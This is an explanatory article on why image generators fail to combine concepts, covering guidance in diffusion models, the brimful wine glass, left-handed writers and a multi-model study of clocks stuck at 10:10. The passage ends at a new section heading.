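# What the systematic failures of image generators show about the limits of concept composition

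## What happens when an image generator is asked to combine concepts?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written request, called the prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion all appeared in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

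Image generators appeal to people largely because they can combine concepts. The web has many photographs of cats but few or none of a cat in a spacesuit reading a newspaper on the Moon, yet the models can usually handle such requests. For years, though, they failed at requests that sound easier, such as a wine glass filled to the brim.

### From prompt to picture

Most of these systems have been diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random pixels and removing noise step by step. To train one, developers take an image x from a very large set of captioned images and mix in random noise ε. The mixture is z = αx + σε, where α and σ set the amounts of image and noise. A neural network receives z, the noise level and the caption, and estimates ε. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that estimate at every noise level, from faint grain to pure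 static.

The noise estimate supplies the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. The score is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log p(z), and the network's noise estimate is approximately the score multiplied by −σ (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). Subtracting the estimated noise therefore moves the image toward higher probability. "Probable" here means probable given the training images, so a kind of picture that is rare in the training set has low probability, however common its subject may be in the world.

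Generation then goes as follows.

1. A text encoder, a neural network that developers usually train separately, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word.
2. The program fills a canvas with random noise. A different patch of noise will give a different image for the same prompt.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the canvas, using the vectors as its condition (any information that steers generation). The program removes part of that noise and feeds the result back in. Ho and Salimans compared 128, 256 and 1,024 such rounds and found 256 a good balance of quality and speed. Newer methods get by with a few rounds, or even one.
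4. A decoder produces the final pixels. Many models do their denoising on a compressed version of the image to save work. Stable Diffusion, for instance, denoises a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, and its decoder expands the grid to 512 × 512 pixels.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes generation as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. The number and position of objects tend to take shape while the canvas is still mostly noise, and later steps mainly add texture, so a picture that starts with two cups rarely ends up with three. The text encoder is an earlier bottleneck, because the denoising network receives the encoder's vectors rather than the words. If the vectors for "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" are nearly alike, denoising cannot recover which colour belongs to which object.

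### Guidance

Without further help a diffusion model tends to follow its prompt loosely. Nearly all of them therefore use classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans introduced. During training, developers blank out the caption at random, typically for about one image in ten, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each round of generation the program obtains both predictions and combines them:

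$$\text{guided} = \text{unconditional} + w \times (\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional})$$

At a guidance weight of w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1, guidance exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. For example, if the network would raise a pixel's red value by 0.2 without a prompt and by 0.5 for "red circle", the guided change at w = 5 is 0.2 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.7.

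By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals ∇ log p(c|z), the direction that would raise an ideal classifier's confidence that the noisy image z matches the prompt c. Guidance is therefore meant to sample from a distribution proportional to p(z) · p(c|z)^w, in which the match with the prompt counts w times. But Lai and colleagues show that following guided scores does not in general draw samples from that distribution, even when every prediction is exact.

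Stronger guidance makes the images less varied. Ho and Salimans measured this effect on 64 × 64 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. (Their w is one less than the w used here, so the values below are converted.) Between w = 1 and w = 5, the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can name with confidence, rose from about 54 to 260. The FID, a distance between the generated images as a group and the real ones, fell from 1.8 to 1.55 at w = 1.1 and then rose to about 26. Above w = 1.1, then, individual images kept getting easier to recognise while the collection became less like real photographs. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) plots the same effect on a toy dataset, where guided samples lose their outliers and cluster in the centre of the data.

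That bunching probably strengthens a model's defaults, which are what it draws when the prompt doesn't specify a detail, such as a clock at 10:10 when no time is given. Guidance removes unusual versions of a concept and keeps the typical one, so it helps much less when a user wants an unusual version. If the words "to the brim" barely change the conditional prediction, they add almost nothing to the difference in the formula, and their effect stays small even with a larger w.

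### What systems of 2025 and 2026 add

This account fits Stable Diffusion and its relatives well, but the newest commercial products less well. One change was that, in ChatGPT, a language model rewrote the user's request into a longer, more explicit prompt before DALL·E 3 generated the image.

OpenAI then replaced the diffusion approach. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and the image generation that ChatGPT gained in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece and predicts each piece from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The new generator is also part of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound together, and OpenAI says this lets image generation use everything the larger model knows.

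*ReasonUni* (2026) uses a research model of this kind, X-Omni. X-Omni converts an image into tokens, which are entries from a fixed codebook, and handles them the same way it handles words. One network can therefore describe a picture by producing text from image tokens, or draw one by producing image tokens from text. A separate decoder then turns the image tokens into colours, but the layout and content are settled before it starts.

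Other developers have kept diffusion, either putting a language model in front of a diffusion module to supply its condition or fusing the two in one network. *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026) argues that the first design prevents the system from making full use of its understanding while it draws. The paper also concluded, in April 2026, that the whole family of models still struggled with complex, logically structured images.

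Later that month OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 with a "thinking mode". According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the mode adds reasoning and tool use, including live web search, and can turn a basic prompt into a researched image. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model plans the composition and works out spatial relationships before it generates the image. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) cites several research projects that found gains when a model thinks in text before it generates an image.

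A request to combine concepts can therefore reach the drawing stage in a much easier form. "Seven candles, three of them lit" might arrive as a plan that gives each candle's position and whether it is lit. The drawing stage still has to carry out the plan. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and its successor Images 2.5 don't describe the architecture, so when such a request succeeds, outsiders mostly cannot tell which stage was responsible.

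### Seen, unseen and out of range

A concept is a visual factor that a request can name, such as an object, a colour, a pose, a state (full or empty, for example), a number, a relation or a style. Each concept can take different values, such as red or blue for colour, and a combination sets the values of several concepts at once.

Suppose a researcher trains a small model on drawings that each contain one to three shapes. The shapes are circles, squares, triangles and stars in red, green, blue or yellow, which gives sixteen possible combinations. The researcher leaves out the blue star, the red triangle, the green circle and the yellow square, so each shape still appears in three colours. Coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in the training data, is then 12 out of 16, or 75%.

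A request for a red circle tests a seen combination. The model may put the circle somewhere new, so the picture can be original even though the pairing is familiar. A request for a blue star tests an unseen combination of seen values, since the training set has blue things and it has stars. A request for five shapes tests extrapolation, because the training drawings stopped at three and the value itself lies outside their range. (Orange would be an awkward case. No training drawing contains it, yet it lies between red and yellow.)

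The training objective doesn't determine what the model will draw when asked for a blue star, a pairing missing from its training data. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice, where the training images contain peacocks and rice but never together. Training can make the model match reality only on combinations that occur in the data, so it might produce arbitrary results for the missing one. Two networks could draw all twelve familiar pairings equally well, but one might draw a proper blue star and the other a blue circle. Kong and colleagues use the term compositional generalisation when a model that is right on the training combinations is also right on a strictly larger set. An important example is the set of all pairings of values that appear separately in the training data, here all sixteen. Explaining why some networks generalise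 this way is a task for the theory of composition.

A coverage figure also doesn't show which combinations are missing. If the researcher had removed the red, green and blue stars and the green circle, coverage would still be 75%, but every star in the training set would be yellow, so the model could not learn whether "star" means a shape or a yellow shape. The gap in photographs of wine glasses is more like this one, because hardly any show a glass full to the brim.

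Users can request far more than sixteen combinations. A vocabulary of 1,000 objects, 20 colours, 20 poses and 10 counts yields 4 million, and a scene with two such items has about 8 trillion possibilities. No collection of images covers more than a tiny fraction of these, so a useful image generator must usually get unseen combinations right.

Models can also succeed or fail at extrapolation, and the training images alone do not determine which. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained diffusion models on CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple coloured solids. Each training scene had one to three objects, and the models were conditioned on the objects' positions. Bradley then tested the models with more than three positions. A model that received the positions as marks on a grid sometimes succeeded with seven objects. Another model,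 with the same architecture and training images, received the positions as a list and failed beyond three.

### Why outsiders cannot sort the cases

With the coloured shapes, anyone can sort a request into one of these cases by looking through the training set. Commercial developers do not publish their training sets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the sources only broadly, as the public internet, material from third-party partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI also filters the data to maintain quality, reduce personal information and limit harmful content. Readers cannot tell from this whether a given combination was in the training data.

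A striking success is therefore weaker evidence of composition than it looks. Bradley takes the prompt "a photograph of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks", which text-to-image models handle convincingly and which their training data probably lacked, but concedes that the data may have included cats eating sushi. Even without an exact match, the data may hold something close enough to copy with small changes. A system like Images 2.0 can also search the web while it works on a request. And because OpenAI trains partly on what its users supply, a failure that becomes a popular joke could end up in the next model's training data. If that model then passed the test, the result would show little about composition in general.

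Failures are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a user asks a commercial model for a blue star on a red square and gets a red star on a blue square. The training images may have lacked blue stars, or included plenty with captions that never mentioned the colour. The text encoder may have failed to encode which colour went with which shape. A language model may have garbled the request while rewriting it, or strong guidance may have pushed the image towards a more common pairing.

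When a prompt comes close to breaking a company's rules, the system may also avoid the requested image by design. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. Before any filter acted, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the gap to training the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. Users may find it hard to tell this avoidance from an inability to draw the subject.

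To separate these causes, researchers use models whose training images are public or train small models on images they choose themselves. The small models are far simpler than the commercial products, so applying their results to those products involves some guesswork.

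## Why did image generators draw half-full wine glasses and right-handed writers?

In the last week of February 2025, Alex O'Connor, who makes videos about philosophy, published one about ChatGPT's failure to draw a full glass of wine. (A reader's comment of 1 March on Language Log's *Another elephant in the room* (2025) dates the video to a few days earlier.) At the time, ChatGPT generated images with DALL·E 3. O'Connor asked for a glass of red wine filled to the brim, but the glasses were about half full, even after he pointed out the mistake and asked again. According to Video Highlight's summary of the video, *Why Can’t ChatGPT Draw a Full Glass of Wine?*, asking for an orange liquid instead of wine didn't help.

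O'Connor linked the failure to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that every simple idea in the mind copies an earlier sense experience. Hume raised a possible exception, suggesting that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one might still imagine the missing shade. O'Connor tried this on ChatGPT, which recovered a deleted shade by blending its two neighbours. Blending doesn't work for the wine, because mixing a picture of an empty glass with one of a full glass gives a ghostly overlay. The missing blue also lies between shades that are present, but if the wine photographs in the training set stop at two-thirds full, drawing a glass filled to the brim requires extrapolating beyond them.

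### From DALL·E 3 to the models of 2026

Members of OpenAI's developer forum tried to get a full glass of wine in a thread called *Why Can't ChatGPT*. One used ChatGPT's selection tool to mark the empty part of the glass, which didn't work. Another asked for several glasses, each fuller than the last, then tried adding measuring lines, then described a wine glass while calling it a beer mug and avoiding the word "wine". "Gross overexaggeration" finally worked. So DALL·E 3 could apparently draw something like a full glass, but it rarely did so from ordinary wording.

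GPT-4o's image generator replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 25 March 2025, the date on OpenAI's Swedish launch announcement, *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o* (2025). That month, Patterson's *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025) described drawing a full glass of wine as an informal test of image generators, like asking a chatbot how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* reported that ChatGPT could finally pass it.

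Some users disagreed. On Hacker News, jjbinx007 wrote that ChatGPT still couldn't draw a full glass, even after follow-up questions, and another user replied with a successful picture and the long, explicit prompt behind it. The rollout probably caused part of the confusion. Willison noted in *Introducing 4o image generation* that OpenAI was switching users over gradually, and that at first nothing on the screen showed which generator had made an image. Some of the reported GPT-4o failures may therefore have been DALL·E pictures.

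Dated wine-glass tests of other companies' generators from mid-2025 are hard to find. There is better evidence that GPT-4o improved on more than wine glasses. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Davis gave ChatGPT three chances at each of a set of odd requests and described the mistake after each failed attempt. In November 2024 it failed on 11 of them. By July 2025 it did much better, though it still got some wrong.

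Around March 2026, Wacht, in *Follow Up*, asked Google's Nano Banana 2 for a "full glass of wine" and got a generous pour with a gap at the top. When a second prompt specified wine up to the brim, with no gap and no overflow, the model drew it correctly. A couple of images from one user are little evidence of how reliable the model is, but they suggest that it still left a gap by default and that explicit instructions could override this by 2026. The wine glass has meanwhile become a stock test for image models. The prompt in OpenRouter's *Full wine glass*, part of a set of comparisons between image models, specifies white wine level with the rim, seen straight on at eye level. OpenRouter chose it to check "whether a model follows the prompt or the prior", where the prior is what the model would draw without the instruction.

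In Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, computer scientist David Reid took GPT-4o's success as a sign that it grasps abstract ideas such as fullness. One kind of picture is weak evidence for that, since GPT-4o may have been trained on more images of glasses filled to the brim than DALL·E 3 was. Davis's results are better evidence of a general improvement because they cover many unrelated requests.

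### Left-handed writers

People complain that image generators put the pen in the right hand even when the prompt says "left". The evidence is thin and consists mostly of examples that users have posted. No published study seems to have measured how often explicit requests for left-handed writers fail, or how much the newest models have improved.

Researchers have studied which hand image generators show people using when the prompt doesn't specify one. About one person in ten is left-handed, so a model that draws most people as right-handed in these cases roughly matches the world. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (November 2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for patterns in how Gemini 3.1 Flash Image handles such prompts. The paper is mainly about a statistical method for finding habits of AI models without reporting flukes, and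 handedness is one of its five test cases.

A second Gemini model ran the search. It proposed a pattern, chose the statistical test in advance, and wrote prompts for images of people writing, throwing, eating or playing instruments, without mentioning a hand. It then labeled each image as left-handed, right-handed or impossible to tell. Each search could use up to 400 images. The researchers then used 100 new prompts to retest each pattern that passed, and nearly all held up, about 13 per search. When they instead asked Gemini directly about its own habits, only about half of its claims held up in the retest.

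The only pattern that Madras and colleagues describe in detail is that the model drew a significantly higher proportion of right-handed actions for sports, such as pitching a baseball or serving a tennis ball, than for everyday tasks, such as writing notes or peeling fruit. This is a little surprising, because left-handers are more common among professional baseball pitchers than in the general population. The paper doesn't give an overall share of right-handed images, so it doesn't show how often the model draws writers right-handed. If anything, the right-hand default seems weaker for writing than for sports.

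### How a default can outweigh the words

A model's default for an object can be so strong that asking for something else doesn't change it, which would explain both cases. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this prior dominance and gives the example of "a thorny dolphin". Ordinary dolphins are common in training data and thorny ones are nearly absent, so during denoising the image drifts towards an ordinary dolphin and the thorns disappear, even if the model can draw thorns well on something else.

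Some invented numbers show how this could work for wine. Suppose that a training set contains 100,000 photographs of ordinary pours and 100 of glasses filled to the brim. The caption "full glass of wine" appears on 2,000 of the ordinary pours (2%) and 20 of the glasses filled to the brim (20%). The caption is ten times as likely on a photograph of a glass filled to the brim, but 2,000 of the 2,020 photographs that have it show an ordinary pour. A model that reproduces its training data faithfully will therefore respond to "full glass of wine" with an ordinary pour about 99% of the time.

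Guidance changes the picture. With guidance weight w, the ideal version of the method counts the match with the prompt w times, so the odds of a brimful glass are

$$\frac{100}{100{,}000} \times 10^{w}$$

The odds of a brimful glass are 1 to 100 at w = 1, even at w = 3, and 100 to 1 at w = 5. So if the caption is even moderately informative, strong guidance should overcome a thousand-to-one default. This result depends heavily on the factor of ten, though. The table shows the share of brimful glasses if the phrase is ten times, exactly, or half as likely to accompany a photograph of a brimful glass as one of an ordinary glass. All the numbers are invented.

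| Guidance weight | Ten times as likely | Equally likely | Half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The case in the last column is plausible. People who photograph a brimful glass may well caption it "oops" or "long day" and use "a full glass of wine" for a generous restaurant pour. The phrase would then be associated with the wrong image, and increasing the guidance would make the error worse.

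Real guidance only approximates this formula, and a network trained on 20 relevant photographs among millions may not have learned the factor of ten. But the calculation suggests that a lopsided training set alone doesn't explain a failure that survives strong guidance, and that the words must also be a poor way to distinguish the two kinds of picture.

Ni and colleagues offer some evidence that the object and the rare attribute compete during denoising. Their method has the model draw one reference picture of the object and another of the attribute. At each step it estimates what the finished image will look like and measures its similarity to both references. In the early steps, if the attribute is fading, the method pushes the image towards the attribute's reference and away from the object's. Later it does the reverse if the object is being lost. This improved results on two benchmarks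 of unusual combinations. The method adds no training, so a model that it can steer to a thorny dolphin already had what it needed to draw one. The method doesn't carry over directly to wine, however, because a fill level can't be drawn by itself as a reference picture.

Clocks have a similar default, a time of 10:10 that written instructions shift only partly, according to *It's Always 10:10* (2026).

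### What a model draws unasked and what it can draw when asked

A single failed prompt doesn't show whether the model has a strong default, lacks an ability, or both. The *DIMCIM* benchmark (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. Its Does-It metric covers what a model draws when the prompt leaves an attribute open, and its Can-It metric covers what the model draws when the prompt names the attribute.

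The benchmark starts from human-written captions for photographs of 30 types of everyday object. A language model removes the attributes to make generic prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and then adds attributes back one at a time, as in "A metal table in a living room". This yields 930 generic prompts and 14,641 specific ones, covering 494 attributes. The researchers generated 30 images for every specific prompt and the same total number for the generic ones.

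The scores come from a model that answers questions about images. It estimates the probability of a "yes" to questions such as "Does this figure show a metal dining table?" An attribute's score is its average probability minus the average for rival attributes, such as wood or glass. With generic prompts, a large positive or negative score means that the image generator strongly favours or neglects that attribute. The Does-It metric is 1 minus the average absolute value of these scores, so higher values mean more varied defaults. The Can-It metric is the average score of the attribute specified in the prompt.

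| Model (parameters) | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (1.5 billion) | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int, a Meta in-house model (1.9 billion) | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion) | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The larger models follow instructions better and have narrower defaults, but the differences are modest and the trend isn't perfectly regular. The largest model has a lower Can-It score than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Stronger guidance has the same two effects. In Flow-Int, increasing the guidance weight from 2 to 7.5 raised Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315 and lowered Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802. Most of the Can-It gain came by a weight of 5.

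Many defaults were easy to override. All four models drew passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds by default, but could produce military aeroplanes, glass tables or flying birds when prompted. Colours, materials and patterns were generally easy to change.

To see where defaults come from, Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a public collection of about 12 million captioned web images. They found the training images that showed each object, scored their attributes with the same question-answering model, and compared the results with images the trained model drew from generic prompts. The correlation across all pairs of object and attribute was 0.85, which means the training images account for a bit over 70% of the variation in the model's defaults. Bowls, for example, were mostly ceramic and seldom wooden in both sets. The true figure might be lower, since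 the same scorer judged both sets and its quirks would show up in both. The result also comes from one fairly small model and covers only its defaults, so it doesn't show that rare attributes fail when a user asks for them.

Rarity in the training images doesn't explain every failure. Flying birds were relatively common in those images, but the model seldom drew them from generic prompts. Teotia and colleagues warn that adding more such images might not fix a case like this, but they don't explain why it happens. One possibility is that the generic prompts keep their original settings, many of which may suggest a perched bird.

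Other exceptions ran the opposite way. Flow-Int drew full refrigerators when the prompt didn't mention their contents, but struggled to draw them when the prompt specified a "full" one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the same problem with birds with closed wings, and most of the models mixed up "open" and "closed" when the prompt used those words. None of the four models could reliably draw an upside-down bowl, and only FLUX.1-dev struggled to draw a boat on land.

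### Missing images, misleading captions or weak text encoders

The usual explanation for the half-full wine glass is that the training data contain almost no pictures of full ones. This is probably true, but it can't fully explain the failure, because other drinks are often filled to the brim. One member of the OpenAI forum gave the example of beer mugs. If a model had learned fill level separately from the vessel, a full wine glass would be just another unseen combination, no harder in principle than a blue star. The failure suggests that DALL·E 3 had instead learned the wine glass and its usual fill level as a single concept.

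In the beer mug trick, calling the vessel a mug and leaving out the word "wine" did not fix the picture as long as the prompt still described a wine glass. If a misleading phrase were the only problem, avoiding it should have helped. The same goes for O'Connor's orange liquid. This evidence is weak, though, because ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before DALL·E 3 received them, and neither the forum member nor the summary of O'Connor's video gives the rewritten wording.

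Captions look like a better explanation for the failures that remained in 2026. Another member of the forum argued, half in jest, that a full glass of wine is a half-full glass, because that is how restaurants pour it. Nano Banana 2's first picture for Wacht fits that reading, and a more explicit prompt was enough to change it. Captions could matter even more for handedness. Drawing a left-handed writer requires no unfamiliar shapes, since the picture could be a mirrored photograph of a right-handed one, apart from the reversed text. But few captions mention the writer's hand, and "left" is ambiguous because the left hand appears on the right side of the picture when a writer faces the camera. A model could therefore be trained on many pictures of left-handed writers without learning what "left-handed" means.

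A third possible cause is the text encoder, which may give "full" and "half full" nearly the same vectors. In the most telling case, the model failed when asked for a full refrigerator, even though it had evidently seen full refrigerators and could draw them, so missing images can't be the reason. The fault must lie in the captions, the encoder or the way the denoising network uses the encoder's output, but the benchmark can't show which.

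GPT-4o's success in March 2025 does not establish that the encoder was at fault. OpenAI moved image generation inside the language model, which Every's *Vibe Check* singled out as the main novelty, but it gave up diffusion at the same time and presumably changed the training data and captions as well. Any of these changes could have enabled the model to draw a full glass. Retraining one model on pictures of full glasses, with everything else held fixed, is a cleaner test of how much the missing images mattered.

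## Can image generators draw the clock time they are asked for?

Clocks are a better test of whether a model follows instructions than wine glasses or left-handed writers. People can disagree about whether a glass is full, but there is little room to disagree about what time a clock shows, because anyone can compare the hands in a picture with their correct angles. Measured clockwise from the 12, the hour hand at h:m stands at 30 × (h + m/60) degrees and the minute hand at 6 × m degrees, so at 2:35 the hands stand at 77.5° and 210°.

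A lack of images is also a less plausible explanation for clocks than for full wine glasses. Few photographs show wine level with the rim, but clocks in stations, on church towers and on kitchen walls appear in the background of ordinary photographs at every time of day. The web probably lacks captions that mention the time, since hardly anyone who photographs a kitchen writes down what time the clock showed.

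### Why ten past ten

Most image generators draw a clock at 10:10 when the prompt doesn't give a time, probably because of watch advertising. According to *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017), advertisers have commonly used 10:10 since the 1950s, but almost always used 8:20 in the 1920s and 1930s. Both settings are symmetrical and leave the logo visible, but 10:10 looks like a smile and 8:20 like a frown.

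The researchers showed 46 people photographs of twenty watches, each set to 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20. People found the watches more pleasant at 10:10 than at either other time. They were also less reluctant to buy them at 10:10 than at 11:30, though on average they didn't want to buy any of them. Nobody noticed that the watches showed only three different times.

Journalists have noticed the same 10:10 pose in generated images. Around August 2024, Analytics India Magazine's *The Persistent Flaw in Image Models* described asking DALL·E 3 for a clock at 6:30 and getting two pictures of 10:10. FLUX.1 Pro, from the German company Black Forest Labs, did much the same. In January 2025 the photographer Mike Harris tried Adobe's Firefly. In *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?*, he reports that Firefly set watches to 10:10 much more often than clocks. He guessed that this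 was because most watch pictures are product shots, while clocks also appear at weddings and in street scenes. According to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, the artist Brian Moore was still getting "a lot of 10:10s" a year later despite specific prompts.

### Asking for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20

Luca Cazzaniga, an independent researcher, replaced these anecdotes with counts in *It's Always 10:10*. On 7 October 2026 Cazzaniga generated images with 52 models on Magnific, a commercial platform that offers many companies' image generators. Every image was supposed to contain three identical clocks in a row. They were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks, depending on the scene. The description of the clocks never changed, but the request about the time came in four versions:

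1. The prompt mentioned no time.
2. The prompt gave the times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.
3. The prompt described the hands in words. For 2:35, it placed the short hand seven twelfths of the distance between the 2 and the 3, and the long hand on the 7.
4. The prompt used the same words and came with a plain diagram of the three dials, which a script had drawn. One extra line told the model to take only the hand angles and their order from the diagram.

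All 52 models received the first version. The 20 current models, the latest generation from each provider, received all four versions and made nine images for each. Two of these don't accept a general reference image, so the last test covered 18.

Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then read the clocks separately. They weren't told which generator had made an image or the requested times, and they reported the position of each hand instead of the time. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. An image passed only if all three clocks were correct.

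Using AI models to read the clocks is slightly worrying. On ClockBench, Alek Safar's collection of 180 clock faces, the best model read 13.3% correctly at the launch in September 2025, against 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a year later GPT-5.6 Sol Max reached 66.7% and people 90.7%. ClockBench includes mirrored dials and Roman numerals, though, while Cazzaniga's clocks were plain. The two AI readers reached the same verdict on 96% of these plain clocks. A third model settled the rest, except for a handful that Cazzaniga settled. No human has yet checked a sample of the clocks on which the readers agreed, so a mistake that both made would go unnoticed.

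With no time in the prompt, 67% of the images from the 52 models had all three clocks at 10:10. If the times had been random, only about one clock in eighty would have shown 10:10. Newer models did no better, with 69% for the 20 current models and 62% for the 32 older ones. The table covers the current models.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
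| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawn dial | 75% | 2% |

Giving the time in digits helps, but two thirds of the images still have at least one wrong clock. Among the 18 models that could take a drawing, the share of correct images rose from 38% with digits to 75% with the drawing, a gain of 37 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Some images passed only because the tolerances were generous. When Cazzaniga halved them, the share of correct images fell to 19% with digits but only to 69% with the drawing.

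The failure of the worded description is more surprising, because it tells the model where the hands belong. If the only difficulty were working out their positions at 6:50, the description should have helped. It made no detectable difference (4 points worse than digits, with an interval from 10 worse to 1 better). A language model that rewrites the user's request could hardly produce a more explicit prompt than Cazzaniga's, so better wording probably wouldn't be enough for the image generators that failed here.

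### Which models can do it

The average success rate hides large differences between models, since some nearly always succeed and others never do. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were right. If those successes had been spread randomly across images, all three clocks in an image would have been right about 8% of the time, but the actual figure was 34%.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested (of 27) | Correct images: digits (of 9) | Correct images: words (of 9) | Correct images: drawn dial (of 9) |
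|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's two models, Flare and Sunburst, drew every requested time from text alone. Cazzaniga repeated the experiment on a second platform, Higgsfield, with the 12 models available on both and twice as many images per model. Flare and Sunburst again made no mistakes. By October 2026, some image generators could reliably draw a requested time, but most still couldn't.

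The reason for OpenAI's lead isn't public. Model size doesn't seem to explain it, since OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes Flare as the small, fast model of the pair. A system that can run code might draw a reference dial before it starts on the picture, but nothing shows that these models do. OpenAI released a newer version, 2.6, of both models on 4 November, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026).

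Two separate problems seem to cause the errors in the table, a pull towards 10:10 and an inability to turn a stated time into angles. MAI Image 2.5, from Microsoft, is the clearest case of the first, since it drew every clock at 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, digits or a full description of the hands. But a strong default doesn't explain all the failures. Seedream 5 Pro, from ByteDance, had almost as strong a default as Flux.3, but it drew every requested time from digits while Flux.3 drew none. Ideogram 4.5 seldom chose 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it never got three clocks right from text. Across the 20 models, only 44% of the wrong clocks in the digits test showed 10:10. Most of the others showed an unrelated time, and some had the correct angles with the hour and minute hands swapped.

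With the diagram, MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite each went from getting none of the nine images right to getting all nine. MAI Image 2.5 could evidently draw a clock at 6:50, at least when a picture supplied the angles, but it never did so from text alone. A drawing is therefore the obvious remedy when a model keeps returning to its default, and companies have begun to support this. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* presents a feature called Sketch, which lets users draw a reference directly in ChatGPT.

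The diagram supplied the angles, but some models also copied its look and produced flatter, simpler dials, which may be easier to draw and to read. Cazzaniga suggests controls that would separate the two effects, such as the same diagram without hands, but hasn't run them yet. A diagram at 2:35 already shows the correct time, so success with it is much less impressive than success with digits.

Results for single models are rough. With the diagram, Flux.3 got 7 of 9 images right on Magnific but only 8 of 18 on Higgsfield. Combined scores for the 12 shared models were more consistent, at 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the diagram on Higgsfield, and 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the platform or on one lucky run, but it is little evidence about other models, since both platforms ran the same 12. The study also used only three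 target times and only English prompts, and neither platform discloses what it does to a prompt before the model receives it.

### The right digits on the wrong clock

Before the main experiment, Cazzaniga ran a pilot in which all 52 models received the times in digits, in an earlier version of the prompt. In six of the images, the model had written the requested time somewhere on the clock but drawn the hands at 10:10. In an image from Seedream 4 4K, the date windows of three watches read 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, but the hands of all three showed 10:10.

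The half-full wine glass might have failed because the text encoder lost the instruction before the drawing started. In these images the encoder clearly passed on the digits, and in the Seedream picture they were even matched to the right watches in the right order. The model failed to connect "2:35" with a position of the hands. That fits a training set with many clocks but few captions that give the time, from which a model could learn to copy the characters without learning which hand positions they correspond to. Six images are only weak evidence, though, and the other failures may have other causes.

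Would better training pictures fix this? Cazzaniga can't tell, having changed only the prompts. A study from November 2026 did retrain a model.

### Supplying the angles as numbers

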